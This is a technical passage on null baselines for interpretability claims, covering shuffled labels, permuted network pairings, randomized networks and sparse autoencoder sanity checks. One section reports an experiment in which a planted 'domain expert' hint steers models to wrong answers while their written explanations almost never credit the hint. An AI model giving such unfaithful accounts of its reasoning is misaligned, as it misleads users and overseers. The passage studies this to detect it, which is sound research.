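Kim and colleagues noticed that a set of random images also yields a vector, and that the score of such a vector is meaningless. So they retrained each concept vector, typically 500 times, with a different batch of random images each time, and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. The test removed some odd results, such as a high score for "dotted" on zebras in one layer.

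However, the 500 runs all share the same concept images, so they are not independent. Suppose the "concept" is a fixed set of random images, the vector is a simple difference of averages, both sets are the same size, and all zebra images respond alike to any push. Each run then scores either 0 or 1. The share of runs scoring 1 depends on which random images are in the fixed set, and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 runs and the correction for two tests that Kim and colleagues used, the test accepts the null only if that share is between about 0.45 and 0.55, so about 90% of random concepts would come out significant. The rate in a real network would differ, but more retraining cannot fix the problem.

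A better null comes from redrawing the concept images too. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a later form of the test that compares a concept's scores with those of random images. To get a valid p-value, a researcher could average the 500 scores for the real concept, do the same for each of many random concepts, and apply the Monte Carlo formula to these averages.

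### Eftekharizadeh's cue experiment

The clearest case of a direction that beats a random null but not a shuffled one comes from Eftekharizadeh's study of how models explain their answers. To have a known cause for each answer, Eftekharizadeh added the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong, before each multiple-choice question from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Over 2,116 questions, this cue raised the rate of answering X by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 in Qwen3-8B, from about 22% without it. The explanations credited the expert in only 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of cases, respectively.

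A model could use the cue internally while writing an explanation that doesn't mention the expert. To look for this, Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into 202 development questions for building the method and choosing a layer, 298 selection questions for checking the method, and 1,616 test questions. The results come from 200 to 500 test questions per model, analyzed once under rules fixed beforehand. This precaution mattered for a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, in which one effect was clearly above zero on the selection questions but indistinguishable from zero on the test questions.

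To find a direction for the cue, Eftekharizadeh recorded the activation at the last token before the answer, once with the cue naming X and once with it naming another wrong option, X′. The model for the activation on question i with option c named is

h = αᵢ + β_c + noise,

where αᵢ is the effect of the question and β_c the effect of the option. Subtracting the two recordings cancels αᵢ and leaves β_X′ − β_X plus noise. A least-squares fit to these differences gives an estimate of β for every option, and β_X′ − β_X, rescaled to length 1, is the cue direction. Each question's direction came from a fit to other questions. In Llama-3.2-3B the fit had an R² of 0.95, which means that it predicted 95% of the squared length of the differences on unseen questions. The cue was therefore present in the activations, almost perfectly readable.

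The causal test was to erase the component along this direction and see how the probabilities for the first word of the explanation changed. The answer under discussion stayed fixed at X throughout. On the scale used, 100% is the change that results from actually rewriting the cue to name X′. Eftekharizadeh compared the cue direction with two nulls:

- A covariance-matched random direction, drawn from the activations at the same place.
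- A direction fitted to scrambled labels. For each training question, Eftekharizadeh drew a random permutation of the option letters, applied it to both X and X′, and repeated the fit on the unchanged activations.

In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the cue direction moved the probabilities by 0.28% (95% interval 0.22% to 0.35%). The covariance-matched directions moved them slightly the other way, and the gap was clear with all three random seeds. But directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that a null could reproduce at most half of the effect, measured at the upper end of the 95% interval, so the result failed. The covariance-matched comparison alone would have suggested a small but real causal effect.

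The failure was only partial. The cue direction still beat the scrambled ones with all three seeds, and the interval for the gap excluded zero with two of them. The scrambled directions also carried some information about the cue. Each is a weighted sum of differences produced by changing the cue, so it lies almost entirely in the few dimensions in which activations vary with the option named, whereas a covariance-matched direction lies mostly outside them. The scrambled null therefore tests whether it matters which option a direction stands for, and some of the scrambled directions' effect may come from real sensitivity to the cue.

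Eftekharizadeh also checked what else the scrambling had changed. The fit can compare two options only if a chain of training questions connects them, for example A with C in one question and C with E in another. If scrambling had broken these chains, the null directions would have been poorly determined and too easy to beat. In 3,000 simulated scrambles, the options were always connected, whereas the real labels sometimes split them into two or three separate groups. But the scrambled labels contained three to four times as many distinct pairs of options, and the design does not control for this difference. The edits were similar in size, and the scrambled directions removed 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as the cue direction.

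The evidence from the other two main models was no better. Qwen3-1.7B showed no measurable effect, and in Qwen3-8B the only effect distinguishable from zero was about 0.01%.

Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh added later, passed one of the tests. That test replaced the component along the cue direction with its value when the cue names X′, instead of erasing it. This moved the probabilities by 0.047%, and the scrambled directions reproduced only 16% to 23% of that. But the edit along the cue direction was about three times as large as the edits along the scrambled directions, and about twelve times as large as those along the covariance-matched ones. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, equal edits would raise the scrambled directions' share to somewhere between 40% and 65%, a range that includes the limit of one half. Changing the cue from X to X′ also makes the expert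 disagree with the answer under discussion, so even a pass with equal edits would not show that the explanation depends on which option the expert named.

The three failures mean only "not established", because the edit was narrow. It changed one direction at one token, in layer 2 or 3, which Eftekharizadeh chose because the cue was most readable there. The sentence about the expert was still in the prompt, and later tokens could attend to it directly. An explanation could depend heavily on the cue through that route and still barely change under the edit.

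Patching can be checked in the same way, with a donor run that has a different cue serving as the equivalent of a scrambled label. In a development test on Qwen3-1.7B, patching activations from the answering run into the explaining run shifted the output by 0.194 when the donor had the same cue and by 0.189 when it had the other one. Much of that shift came from misaligned token positions. After Eftekharizadeh corrected the alignment, the difference between donors was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022, so the test detected no effect of the cue's content despite the large initial shift.

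### Permuted pairings between networks

Shuffling also works when there are no labels. To compare two networks, researchers run the same inputs through both, or matched inputs such as images and their captions, and compute a similarity score from the two sets of activations. For the null baseline, they keep both sets but shuffle how the inputs in one are paired with the inputs in the other.

A common score is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall geometry of two sets of activations. If X and Y hold the centered activations, one row per input, then

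CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It ranges from 0 to 1, but unrelated networks do not score 0. For independent noise with equal variance in d dimensions, its value is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated 1,024-dimensional networks would score about 0.5, and two 4,096-dimensional ones about 0.8. Wider networks look more alike for purely statistical reasons.

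This matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge, even between vision and language models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, rechecked the evidence with permuted pairings. They computed the score s for the real pairing and for K random ones, and took as a threshold τ the value at the 95th percentile of all K + 1 scores. The calibrated score is

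s_cal = max[(s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0],

where s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1. If s = 0.64 and τ = 0.52, the calibrated score is 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. Anything at or below the threshold becomes 0, and perfect similarity remains 1. Since researchers usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, Gröger and colleagues took the same maximum within each permutation.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration, which looks like convergence, but fell to 0.45 after it. The calibrated scores did not increase systematically with model size.

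The correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 for another measure, mutual nearest neighbors, which is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbors in one network that are also among its k nearest in the other. Its expected value for unrelated networks is k/(n − 1), about 1% for k = 10 here, and does not depend on width. This result still supports part of the hypothesis, that more capable models are increasingly similar in which inputs they place close together, but Gröger and colleagues found no such similarity in the distances between inputs.

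### Exchangeability

A permutation test is valid only if the data are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that every permitted rearrangement of the labels or pairings is as likely as the one observed. Labels on independently chosen reviews meet this condition, but labels on individual tokens usually don't, because tokens from the same review share a label and have similar activations.

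Suppose a researcher has 100 reviews of 50 tokens each, and two tokens from the same review have a correlation of 0.2 along some direction unrelated to sentiment. This multiplies the variance of the difference between positive and negative averages by 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. Shuffling all 5,000 token labels individually breaks the grouping by review, so the shuffled differences are about 3.3 times too small. At a threshold of 0.05, the direction would appear significant about 55% of the time. Shuffling labels between whole reviews corrects this because it preserves the grouping.

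When a nuisance variable helps predict the labels, the shuffle can be restricted to examples that share the same value of that variable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. They measured each probe's accuracy by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure. For all 50 probes in the main analysis, the AUROC was higher with real labels than with shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and position alone cannot explain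 these gaps.

Time series violate exchangeability in another way. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared vision and language models with networks trained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The recordings came from six people watching the same three hours of a television series. Both brain activity and television scenes change gradually, so moments close in time tend to be neighbors in both kinds of network, whatever the content. A free shuffle destroys this smoothness along with the pairing, so the null scores are too low.

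Waehner and colleagues instead used circular shifts, which move one whole sequence along by some number of time windows and wrap the end around to the beginning. This keeps the order within each sequence and breaks only the match between them. A sequence of 1,080 windows has only 1,079 such shifts, so they could compute them all, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,080. The test assumes that the sequence's statistics stay roughly constant over time. It is also somewhat conservative, because a shift of one or two windows hardly misaligns slowly changing signals.

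The stricter null changed one conclusion. Neighbor overlap between the EEG network FEMBA and the image model DINOv2 rose with FEMBA's size, but the overlap after shifting also rose, because the larger versions had captured more of the shared smoothness. The excess over the null did not consistently grow. When EEG networks were compared with each other, all 78 pairs exceeded the null on neighbor overlap and 75 did on CKA.

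Between EEG and language models, CKA rose with the quality of the EEG network but neighbor overlap did not rise consistently, the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues had found. With only 14 EEG networks and a single television series, this is weak evidence against the revised hypothesis, but it suggests that the surviving claim about neighbor overlap may not hold for every kind of data.

### Keeping the structure of the labels

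Random labels can also differ from real ones in their form. In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) studied a common way to find out what word embeddings encode. Researchers take a table of properties that people have listed for each noun, such as "is a bird" for "raven", and train a model to predict these properties from the nouns' embeddings, here BERT's. One such table has 541 nouns and 2,526 properties, but the average noun has about 13 of them, so nearly all entries are zero. The score, F1, combines the share of the ten top-ranked properties that are correct with the share of the correct properties that appear among those ten.

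| What the model had to predict from BERT | F1 |
|---|---|
| Real properties | 0.25 |
| Random properties, same number per noun | 0.10 |
| Random numbers in every cell | 0.01 |

Filling every cell with random numbers removes both the table's sparsity and its link to the nouns. BERT seems to account for almost the entire score when compared with that null, with an excess of 0.24. The excess falls to 0.15 when the random properties keep the table sparse. Even predicting the real table from itself scored only 0.27 with this method, so the score is also a poor measure of how much BERT encodes about the nouns.

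The 0.10 is surprisingly high. If every property had been equally likely, ten guesses would include 0.05 correct ones on average, for an F1 of about 0.005. The random assignment probably kept some properties more common than others, and a model can raise its F1 by guessing the most common ones for every noun, without using BERT. A cleaner null would keep each noun's list of properties intact and shuffle which noun it belongs to. This preserves the sparsity, the frequency of each property and which properties occur together, and removes only the link to the embeddings.

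In another test, Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced only the category properties, so that a raven might become a fruit or a building. F1 dropped from 0.25 to 0.23. They take this as evidence that good predictions do not show that embeddings contain specific knowledge. But categories are a minority of most nouns' properties, so an average over all properties could not have dropped far. Scoring the category properties separately would have been more informative.

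For some claims, no rearrangement of the data keeps enough structure, so researchers generate artificial data instead. Neuroscientists had this problem when testing the finding that activity in the motor cortex rotates through a low-dimensional space during movement. Neurons fire smoothly over time and in correlation with one another, and an analysis that searches many dimensions for rotations may find them in any such data. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) developed a method for generating surrogate datasets to compare with the real one. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* explains that the surrogates match the real data's means and its correlations across time, neurons and experimental conditions. If rotations are separate from these simpler features, they should be stronger in the real data than in the surrogates.

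The same reasoning applies to shapes in a network's activations. Suppose a model's activations for the seven days of the week form a circle. If the similarity between two days depends only on how many days apart they are, and adjacent days are the most similar, the activations will automatically form a circle when plotted on their two main axes of variation. Surrogates with the same correlations between days would also form a circle, so the circle would add nothing to the observation that adjacent days are similar.

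A result can also fail to beat its surrogates because there is too little data. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotations in neural activity that were significant against 1,000 surrogate datasets. The rotations were no longer significant after the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match their much smaller set of muscle and movement signals.

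## Untrained and re-randomized networks

A direction that beats its shuffled-label null depends on the labels, but the network may not have learned it during training. A probe can tell words apart even in a network with random weights. To find out what training contributed, researchers repeat the whole analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture.

A network represents a property if the kind of method named in the claim, such as a linear probe, can recover the property from the network's activations. It learned to represent the property only if training is the reason the method works. An untrained network can meet the first condition but not the second, so it is the natural null baseline for claims about learning.

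### Saliency maps and the 2018 test

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map explains what a network learned, it should change when the learned weights are randomized. They replaced the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 with random values one block at a time, from the output down to the input, in 17 steps. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. In a second test, they randomized only one layer.

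The simplest map is the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Randomizing the weights changed this map a lot. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, gave nearly the same map even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird in the test image stayed visible, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

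Maps from guided backpropagation also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter, sets negative outputs to zero and sums the rest. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for those of the nine nearby units that are on. In a patch of plain sky, all nine units are in the same state, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge, some are on and others are off, so the gradient changes. This happens with any filter, including a random one.

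Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept the principle behind the test but argue that the choice of task confounds it. The only object in a picture of a handwritten digit is the digit, so a good map might highlight it whether or not the network is trained. They built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image put two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso in the trained network and both photographs in the random one. The evidence consists of example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, and that its earlier failure may partly reflect the images.

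Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with how the test measures similarity. A common similarity index contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. The factor is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore get the best possible result, and gradient maps are known to be noisy.

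Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same after randomization. Randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers trained for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to grass, no layer above them can, whatever its weights, so a faithful map leaves out the grass both before and after randomization. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations around a layer, randomizing one layer may hardly change the output. Binder and colleagues found that the class scores of a ResNet-34 before and after randomizing one layer were still clearly correlated. When they blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, the reverse of the 2018 ranking.

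The saliency test is better at detecting methods that ignore the weights than at ranking methods that use them. Its results also depend on which parts of the network are not randomized. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies the test to a vision transformer and lists the parts that keep their trained values, including the normalization layers and the projections that compute attention's queries, keys and values. Without that list, a reader would take "full randomization" to mean that no trained values remained.

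### What each randomized network keeps

For language models, researchers use several kinds of comparison network.

| Comparison network | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at initialization | Architecture and the starting distribution of the weights | Everything training did, including changes in the size of the weights |
| Gaussian weights with the trained means and variances | Architecture and the overall size of each weight matrix | Every pattern within a matrix |
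| The same, but with trained embeddings | Also the learned similarities between tokens | What training put into the layers above the embeddings |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that step | Everything learned later |
| Trained network fed noise | All trained weights | Any consistent link between a token and its input vector |

The last baseline is a null for a different claim, because its weights are fully trained. It gives each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so "dog" has a different vector each time it appears. If a method still seems to find meaningful features there, they are artifacts of the method.

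Randomizing a weight matrix while matching only its mean and variance does not preserve how strongly it stretches inputs in particular directions. Suppose a trained 100 × 100 matrix has entries with mean 0 and variance 1, and one direction accounts for half the sum of its squared entries, or 5,000 out of 10,000. The matrix stretches inputs along that direction by a factor of about 71. A Gaussian matrix with the same mean and variance stretches no direction by more than a factor of about 20. If the trained and randomized networks give different results, the cause could be the loss of this stretching rather than the loss of any particular concept.

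Researchers can test such explanations by giving random weights one property of the trained weights at a time. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures how well a probe can recover a patch of the input from a layer's output, and compares a trained layer with a random layer that receives the same patches. Its controls copy a single property of the trained layer, such as the amounts by which it stretches its inputs (the singular values) or the directions it stretches (the singular vectors). Copying each property shifted recoverability in a consistent direction across models.

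Some randomizations preserve too much of the trained network to serve as null baselines for learning. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) compares seven ways of randomizing the weights of small image classifiers. After most of the weights were deleted, high accuracy depended more on the learned signs of the remaining weights than on their exact values. A shuffle that keeps the signs can therefore produce a network that looks random but still does the task.

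### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied these controls to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025; ICLR 2026). They compared five variants of each Pythia model they used, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters: the trained model, the model at initialization, Gaussian weights with trained embeddings, Gaussian weights without trained embeddings, and the trained model fed noise. They trained a separate SAE for each variant and layer, in most cases on 100 million tokens of web text. Each SAE had 64 latents per activation dimension, with 32 latents active at each token.

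Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE. For each latent, they gave the language model Llama 3.1 70B texts on which the latent fired strongly and asked for an explanation. Llama then used the explanation to judge whether the latent fired on marked tokens in other texts. The explanation score is the AUROC of these judgments, where 0.5 is chance.

In Pythia-6.9B, the explanation scores for the trained model and all three untrained variants overlapped, while the trained model fed noise scored close to chance. Standard measures of how well the SAE rebuilds activations were also broadly similar. The explanation scores separated trained from random networks better in small models, where the random variants scored relatively low. Gaussian weights with the trained variances gave results closer to the trained model's than the weights at initialization did. Heap and colleagues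 suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights.

The explanation score is not very sensitive to the quality of the SAE either. One test on Pythia-1B used very small SAEs, with only twice as many latents as activation dimensions and four latents active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the larger ones, but their latents got similar explanation scores.

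The examples in the paper suggest why random networks do so well. One latent from layer 12 of the untrained Pythia-6.9B fires on the word "trainers". Its strongest examples include trainers at a tennis club, machines for practicing tasks, and running shoes. The latent does not represent the word's meaning, but the word alone predicts perfectly when it fires, so a good explanation is easy to write.

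Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens. For each latent, they took the texts used to write its explanation and computed the share p_t of the latent's total activation that fell on each distinct token t. The entropy in bits is −Σ p_t log₂ p_t, which is 0 for a latent that fires on only one token and 3 for one that fires equally on eight.

| Network | Entropy of latents | Explanation score |
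|---|---|---|
| Trained | Rises in later layers | High |
| Untrained or re-randomized | Low, with no similar rise | Often about as high |
| Trained, fed noise | High at every layer | Near chance |

Neither number is enough alone. The noise control, for example, had high entropy because its latents fired on nothing in particular. In the random networks, latents that fired on more tokens tended to have worse explanations. Only the trained network had many latents that fired on a wide range of tokens and still had accurate explanations.

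An average over latents can easily hide such a difference. The SAE for Pythia-6.9B has about 262,000 latents per layer. If 2% of them represented something abstract, a sample of 100 would contain about two, and they would barely affect the average. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones.

### Three probing tests

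*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same control to linear probes. It runs three tests with 100 random networks each and uses the Monte Carlo p-value.

| What the probe predicts | Null | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | Re-randomized BERT | Every layer beats guessing, but no layer beats the null |
| Part of speech, from BERT | Re-randomized BERT | Only the middle layers beat the null |
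| Latitude and longitude of named places, from Pythia-160m | Random layers above trained embeddings | The final layers beat the null by about 25 standard deviations |

The sentiment result is less strange than it looks. The probe received the average activation over all the tokens in a review. Ignoring the layers above the embeddings, this average is

h = (1/n) Σ_w c_w e_w,

where n is the number of tokens, c_w is how often word w occurs and e_w is its embedding. A probe with weights u computes u·h = (1/n) Σ_w c_w (u·e_w), which gives each word a fixed score and averages the scores. Even if the embeddings are random, a probe with BERT's 768 dimensions can choose the scores of up to 768 words freely, and can make "terrible" negative and "wonderful" positive. The random layers distort this average, but evidently not enough to remove the signal.

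BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The test used 1,000 sentences, so an accuracy of around 80% would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, and a small advantage over the random networks could go unnoticed. The gap between BERT and the random networks also grew in the later layers. But the test does show that when such a probe beats guessing by about 30 points, that margin is not evidence that BERT learned sentiment.

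In the geography test, the null kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The probe's R², the share of the variation in coordinates that it predicted, was about 0.45 at the embeddings and about 0.38 after all the random layers. The trained embeddings must contain some information about geography, since random ones could not place Lyon near Marseille. Because the null and the trained network have the same embeddings, comparing them measures only what the later layers add.

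To show that its layers add spatial information, the trained network must have a final score above 0.45, not just above the random networks' 0.38. A network whose layers passed the embeddings along unchanged would score 0.45 and beat every random network without computing anything about geography. The gap of 25 standard deviations doesn't establish that the trained network exceeds 0.45, because the size of a standard deviation depends on how much the random networks differ from one another. If their R² had a standard deviation of 0.003, the gap would be 0.075, barely more than the 0.07 that the random layers lost. Méloux and colleagues describe the improvement as slight.

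### Cases where training makes a clear difference

Random networks do much worse when a method has to find features that can't be identified from a single token. A knight fork in chess, for instance, depends on the relative positions of several pieces. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers that had learned from board games and found considerably more meaningful structure in the trained transformers than in random ones. Heap and colleagues discuss this result and suggest that language is different because many of its concepts are rare words, so the input is already sparse in a way that matches its meaning.

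In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. This fits the relatively low scores of the small random Pythia models, but it also means that a control that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) gives an even clearer separation, using individual dimensions. It tests whether the signs of a model's activations reveal the concept that a token belongs to. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or emotions, it looks for a dimension whose sign differs between the concept's words and the rest of the vocabulary. A dimension's score is (1 + g)/2, where g is the absolute difference between the two groups in the share of tokens with a positive value. A concept counts as found if its best dimension scores at least 0.75, which requires a difference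 of at least 50 percentage points.

| Model | Average score, trained | Average score, random weights | Concepts found with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The test is hard for a random network because it requires similar responses to different words. A random network can distinguish "lion" from "table", but there is no reason to expect it to respond similarly to "lion" and "horse". Explanation scores don't require this, so a latent that fires on a single word can get a perfect score.

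Chance is a simpler explanation for the 11 concepts in Mistral than the one Nalagatla and colleagues give, which is that similarities between input embeddings survive the random layers. Their explanation fails if the embeddings were random as well, because words for one concept would then be no more alike than any others. Mistral has a smaller vocabulary, so fewer of a concept's words are single tokens, and smaller sets of words are more likely to agree by chance. In a random network, ten words all have the same sign on a given dimension with probability 1/512. About eight of Mistral's 4,096 dimensions would therefore show perfect agreement by chance, which gives a score of about 0.75. Running random sets of words of the same size through the same random network would show whether 11 is more than chance.

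The study also found a pattern that training did not create. Plots of every dimension across the layers showed a diamond-shaped lattice that looked the same for all prompts and also appeared in random networks, where it was symmetric and evenly dense. Training pinched the lattice and made its bands asymmetric and uneven in density.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam et al., 2026) measured which features recur across 162 vision networks. It described each network by 50 dimensions, each with a value for every one of 22,248 images. A dimension's universality is its average similarity to the best-matching dimensions in the other networks, corrected with a null that shuffles the images. Scores for trained networks ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise all scored near the bottom of that range.

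Across the 162 networks, those with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognizing objects (r = 0.74). This correlation does not test whether untrained networks predict brain activity worse, which would require running the same brain analysis on them. An untrained network's low universality shows that its dimensions differ from those that trained networks share, but some of its dimensions might still predict the recordings.

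### What an overlap means

If a feature appears equally often in trained and random networks, one response is to dismiss it as an artifact of the method. Heap and colleagues raise another possibility, which is that the method correctly describes something that random networks do. Suppose that an input x is a sparse combination of underlying features z, so that x = Dz + ε, where ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

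Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The random layer's output, Wx = WDz, is still a sparse combination of the same features, along new directions WD. An SAE that recovers z from Wx has found real features. They were in the text before the network processed it, and the random layer preserved them.

Heap and colleagues also found some evidence for a less favorable account, in which random layers create apparent sparsity themselves. When they passed inputs with no sparse structure through a small random network, SAEs could describe its outputs almost as sparsely as the outputs from structured inputs. If this account is right, some of the latents may correspond to nothing in the text. The paper leaves open which account explains the results for transformers. In the noise control, which removes consistent inputs, the explanation scores fall to near chance, which suggests that consistent inputs matter a lot for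 these scores.

Whether the overlap between trained and random networks is a problem depends on the claim. A monitor that flags prompts mentioning weapons could use a latent that only tracks the word "gun", even if a random network has such a latent too. But a claim that the latent shows the model planning violence would need evidence of a feature that the random network lacks.

Subtracting the random network's score from the trained network's gives a reasonable estimate of what training contributed, but the estimate can be too high or too low. In the geography test, it can be too high because the random layers destroyed information that was already available. It would be too low if a probe classified 80% of reviews correctly on both networks, but relied on individual words in the random one and on a representation that takes account of context in the trained one. The difference in scores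 would then be zero even though training had changed how the network represents sentiment.

A better choice of examples can reveal such a change. Take the four phrases "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad". A classifier that averages fixed word scores can get at most three right, because "not" would have to lower the score of "good" and raise that of "bad". A network that represents the sentiment of the whole phrase can get all four. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest adding a task that a linear probe cannot solve from the tokens. The untrained network should score close to chance on such a task, so most of the trained network's score above chance can be credited to training.

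A random network sometimes preserves more of its input than the trained one. Training can teach a network to discard details that do not help it predict, so a lower score for the trained network does not necessarily mean that the analysis failed. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* reports that the difference between trained and random layers in how much of the input they preserve varies across models.

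### Causal tests on random networks

Some causal methods fit a flexible map before intervening on the network, and these can succeed even on random networks. Ablation mostly avoids this problem, because a random network has no performance to lose.

Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. For example, a task might present two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm would start by computing whether the first pair matches. If the network does the same, some part of its activation should carry that yes-or-no value. To test this, a researcher patches that part from one run into another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct outputs after such swaps is called interchange intervention accuracy.

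The researcher does not know where the value is stored, so a computer searches for an alignment map. This map converts the activation into new coordinates for the swap, then converts the result back. Most studies allow only linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without that restriction.

They proved that, under certain assumptions, a suitable map exists for any algorithm that solves the task and any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output. The first assumption lets a powerful enough map compute the algorithm's answer from the activation, because the activation identifies the input. The second lets the map pick an activation that makes the network give that answer, so the swap succeeds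 because of what the map computes rather than what the network computes.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and a map that memorized every case would not be very worrying. The experiments matter more because they tested learned maps on new examples. For the matching task, Sutter and colleagues used a small network, with invertible neural networks as maps. The most complex map gave over 80% accuracy even when the small network had random weights, compared with 50% for guessing. In practice, though, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map for an algorithm that required storing the first object in full.

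They then tested Pythia models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With an eight-layer map, accuracy under swaps was almost perfect for random models of every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models cannot do the task even after training, and training lowered their accuracy under swaps.

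The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The eight-layer map was almost perfect at every training checkpoint, including the first, so its accuracy is not evidence of whether or when the model learned the algorithm. Linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model's own performance improved, and approached 100% only at the end of training. High accuracy with a linear map is better evidence of learning, because the same search fails on the untrained network.

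This suggests a rule of limiting a map's complexity to a level at which it still fails on random networks. The rule would have excluded the eight-layer map. But it assumes that networks store what they learn in a simple form, and Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence that some concepts are not stored linearly. For such a concept, a map simple enough to fail on random networks might also fail on the trained one, and the control could not then show whether the feature was absent or the map was too simple to find it.

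## Sparse autoencoders with randomly fixed parts

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on random networks and found that the latents scored about as well as those from trained networks. The opposite experiment keeps the trained network and fixes the SAE's encoder or decoder at random values. If a score stays as high with random decoder directions, a high score is not evidence that the SAE found the right directions.

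### What each baseline still learns

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three baselines of this kind:

- The frozen decoder gives each latent a random direction to write and never changes it. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- The frozen encoder makes each latent respond to a fixed random direction in the activations. The decoder still learns what to write when the latent fires.
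- The soft-frozen decoder lets both parts learn, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

None of these is a fully random SAE. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has tens of thousands of detectors fitted to real activations, so the frozen encoder is the better null for scores that depend only on when latents fire.

Korznikov and colleagues trained each variant on 500 million tokens, using activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. In Gemma, the SAEs had 73,728 latents for 2,304 activation dimensions. The main comparisons used two common SAE designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, with about 160 latents active per token. The frozen decoder used covariance-matched directions and the other two baselines used isotropic ones, because these choices gave the best scores. With covariance matching, the frozen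 JumpReLU decoder explained 58% of the variance, up from 46% without it.

They compared the variants on reconstruction and on three other measures:

- Interpretability. This is an explanation score like the one that Heap and colleagues used, but it is the share of correct judgments on 100 texts. Half of the texts activate the latent, so guessing scores 0.5.
- Sparse probing. A classifier predicts a property such as the topic of a news article from the one latent that best separates the classes, or from the best five. Guessing again scores 0.5.
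- Causal editing, from a benchmark called RAVEL. The researchers replace some latents at the word "Paris" with their values at "Tokyo", after a search has learned which ones to replace. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages the rate of intended changes and the rate at which other facts stay the same.

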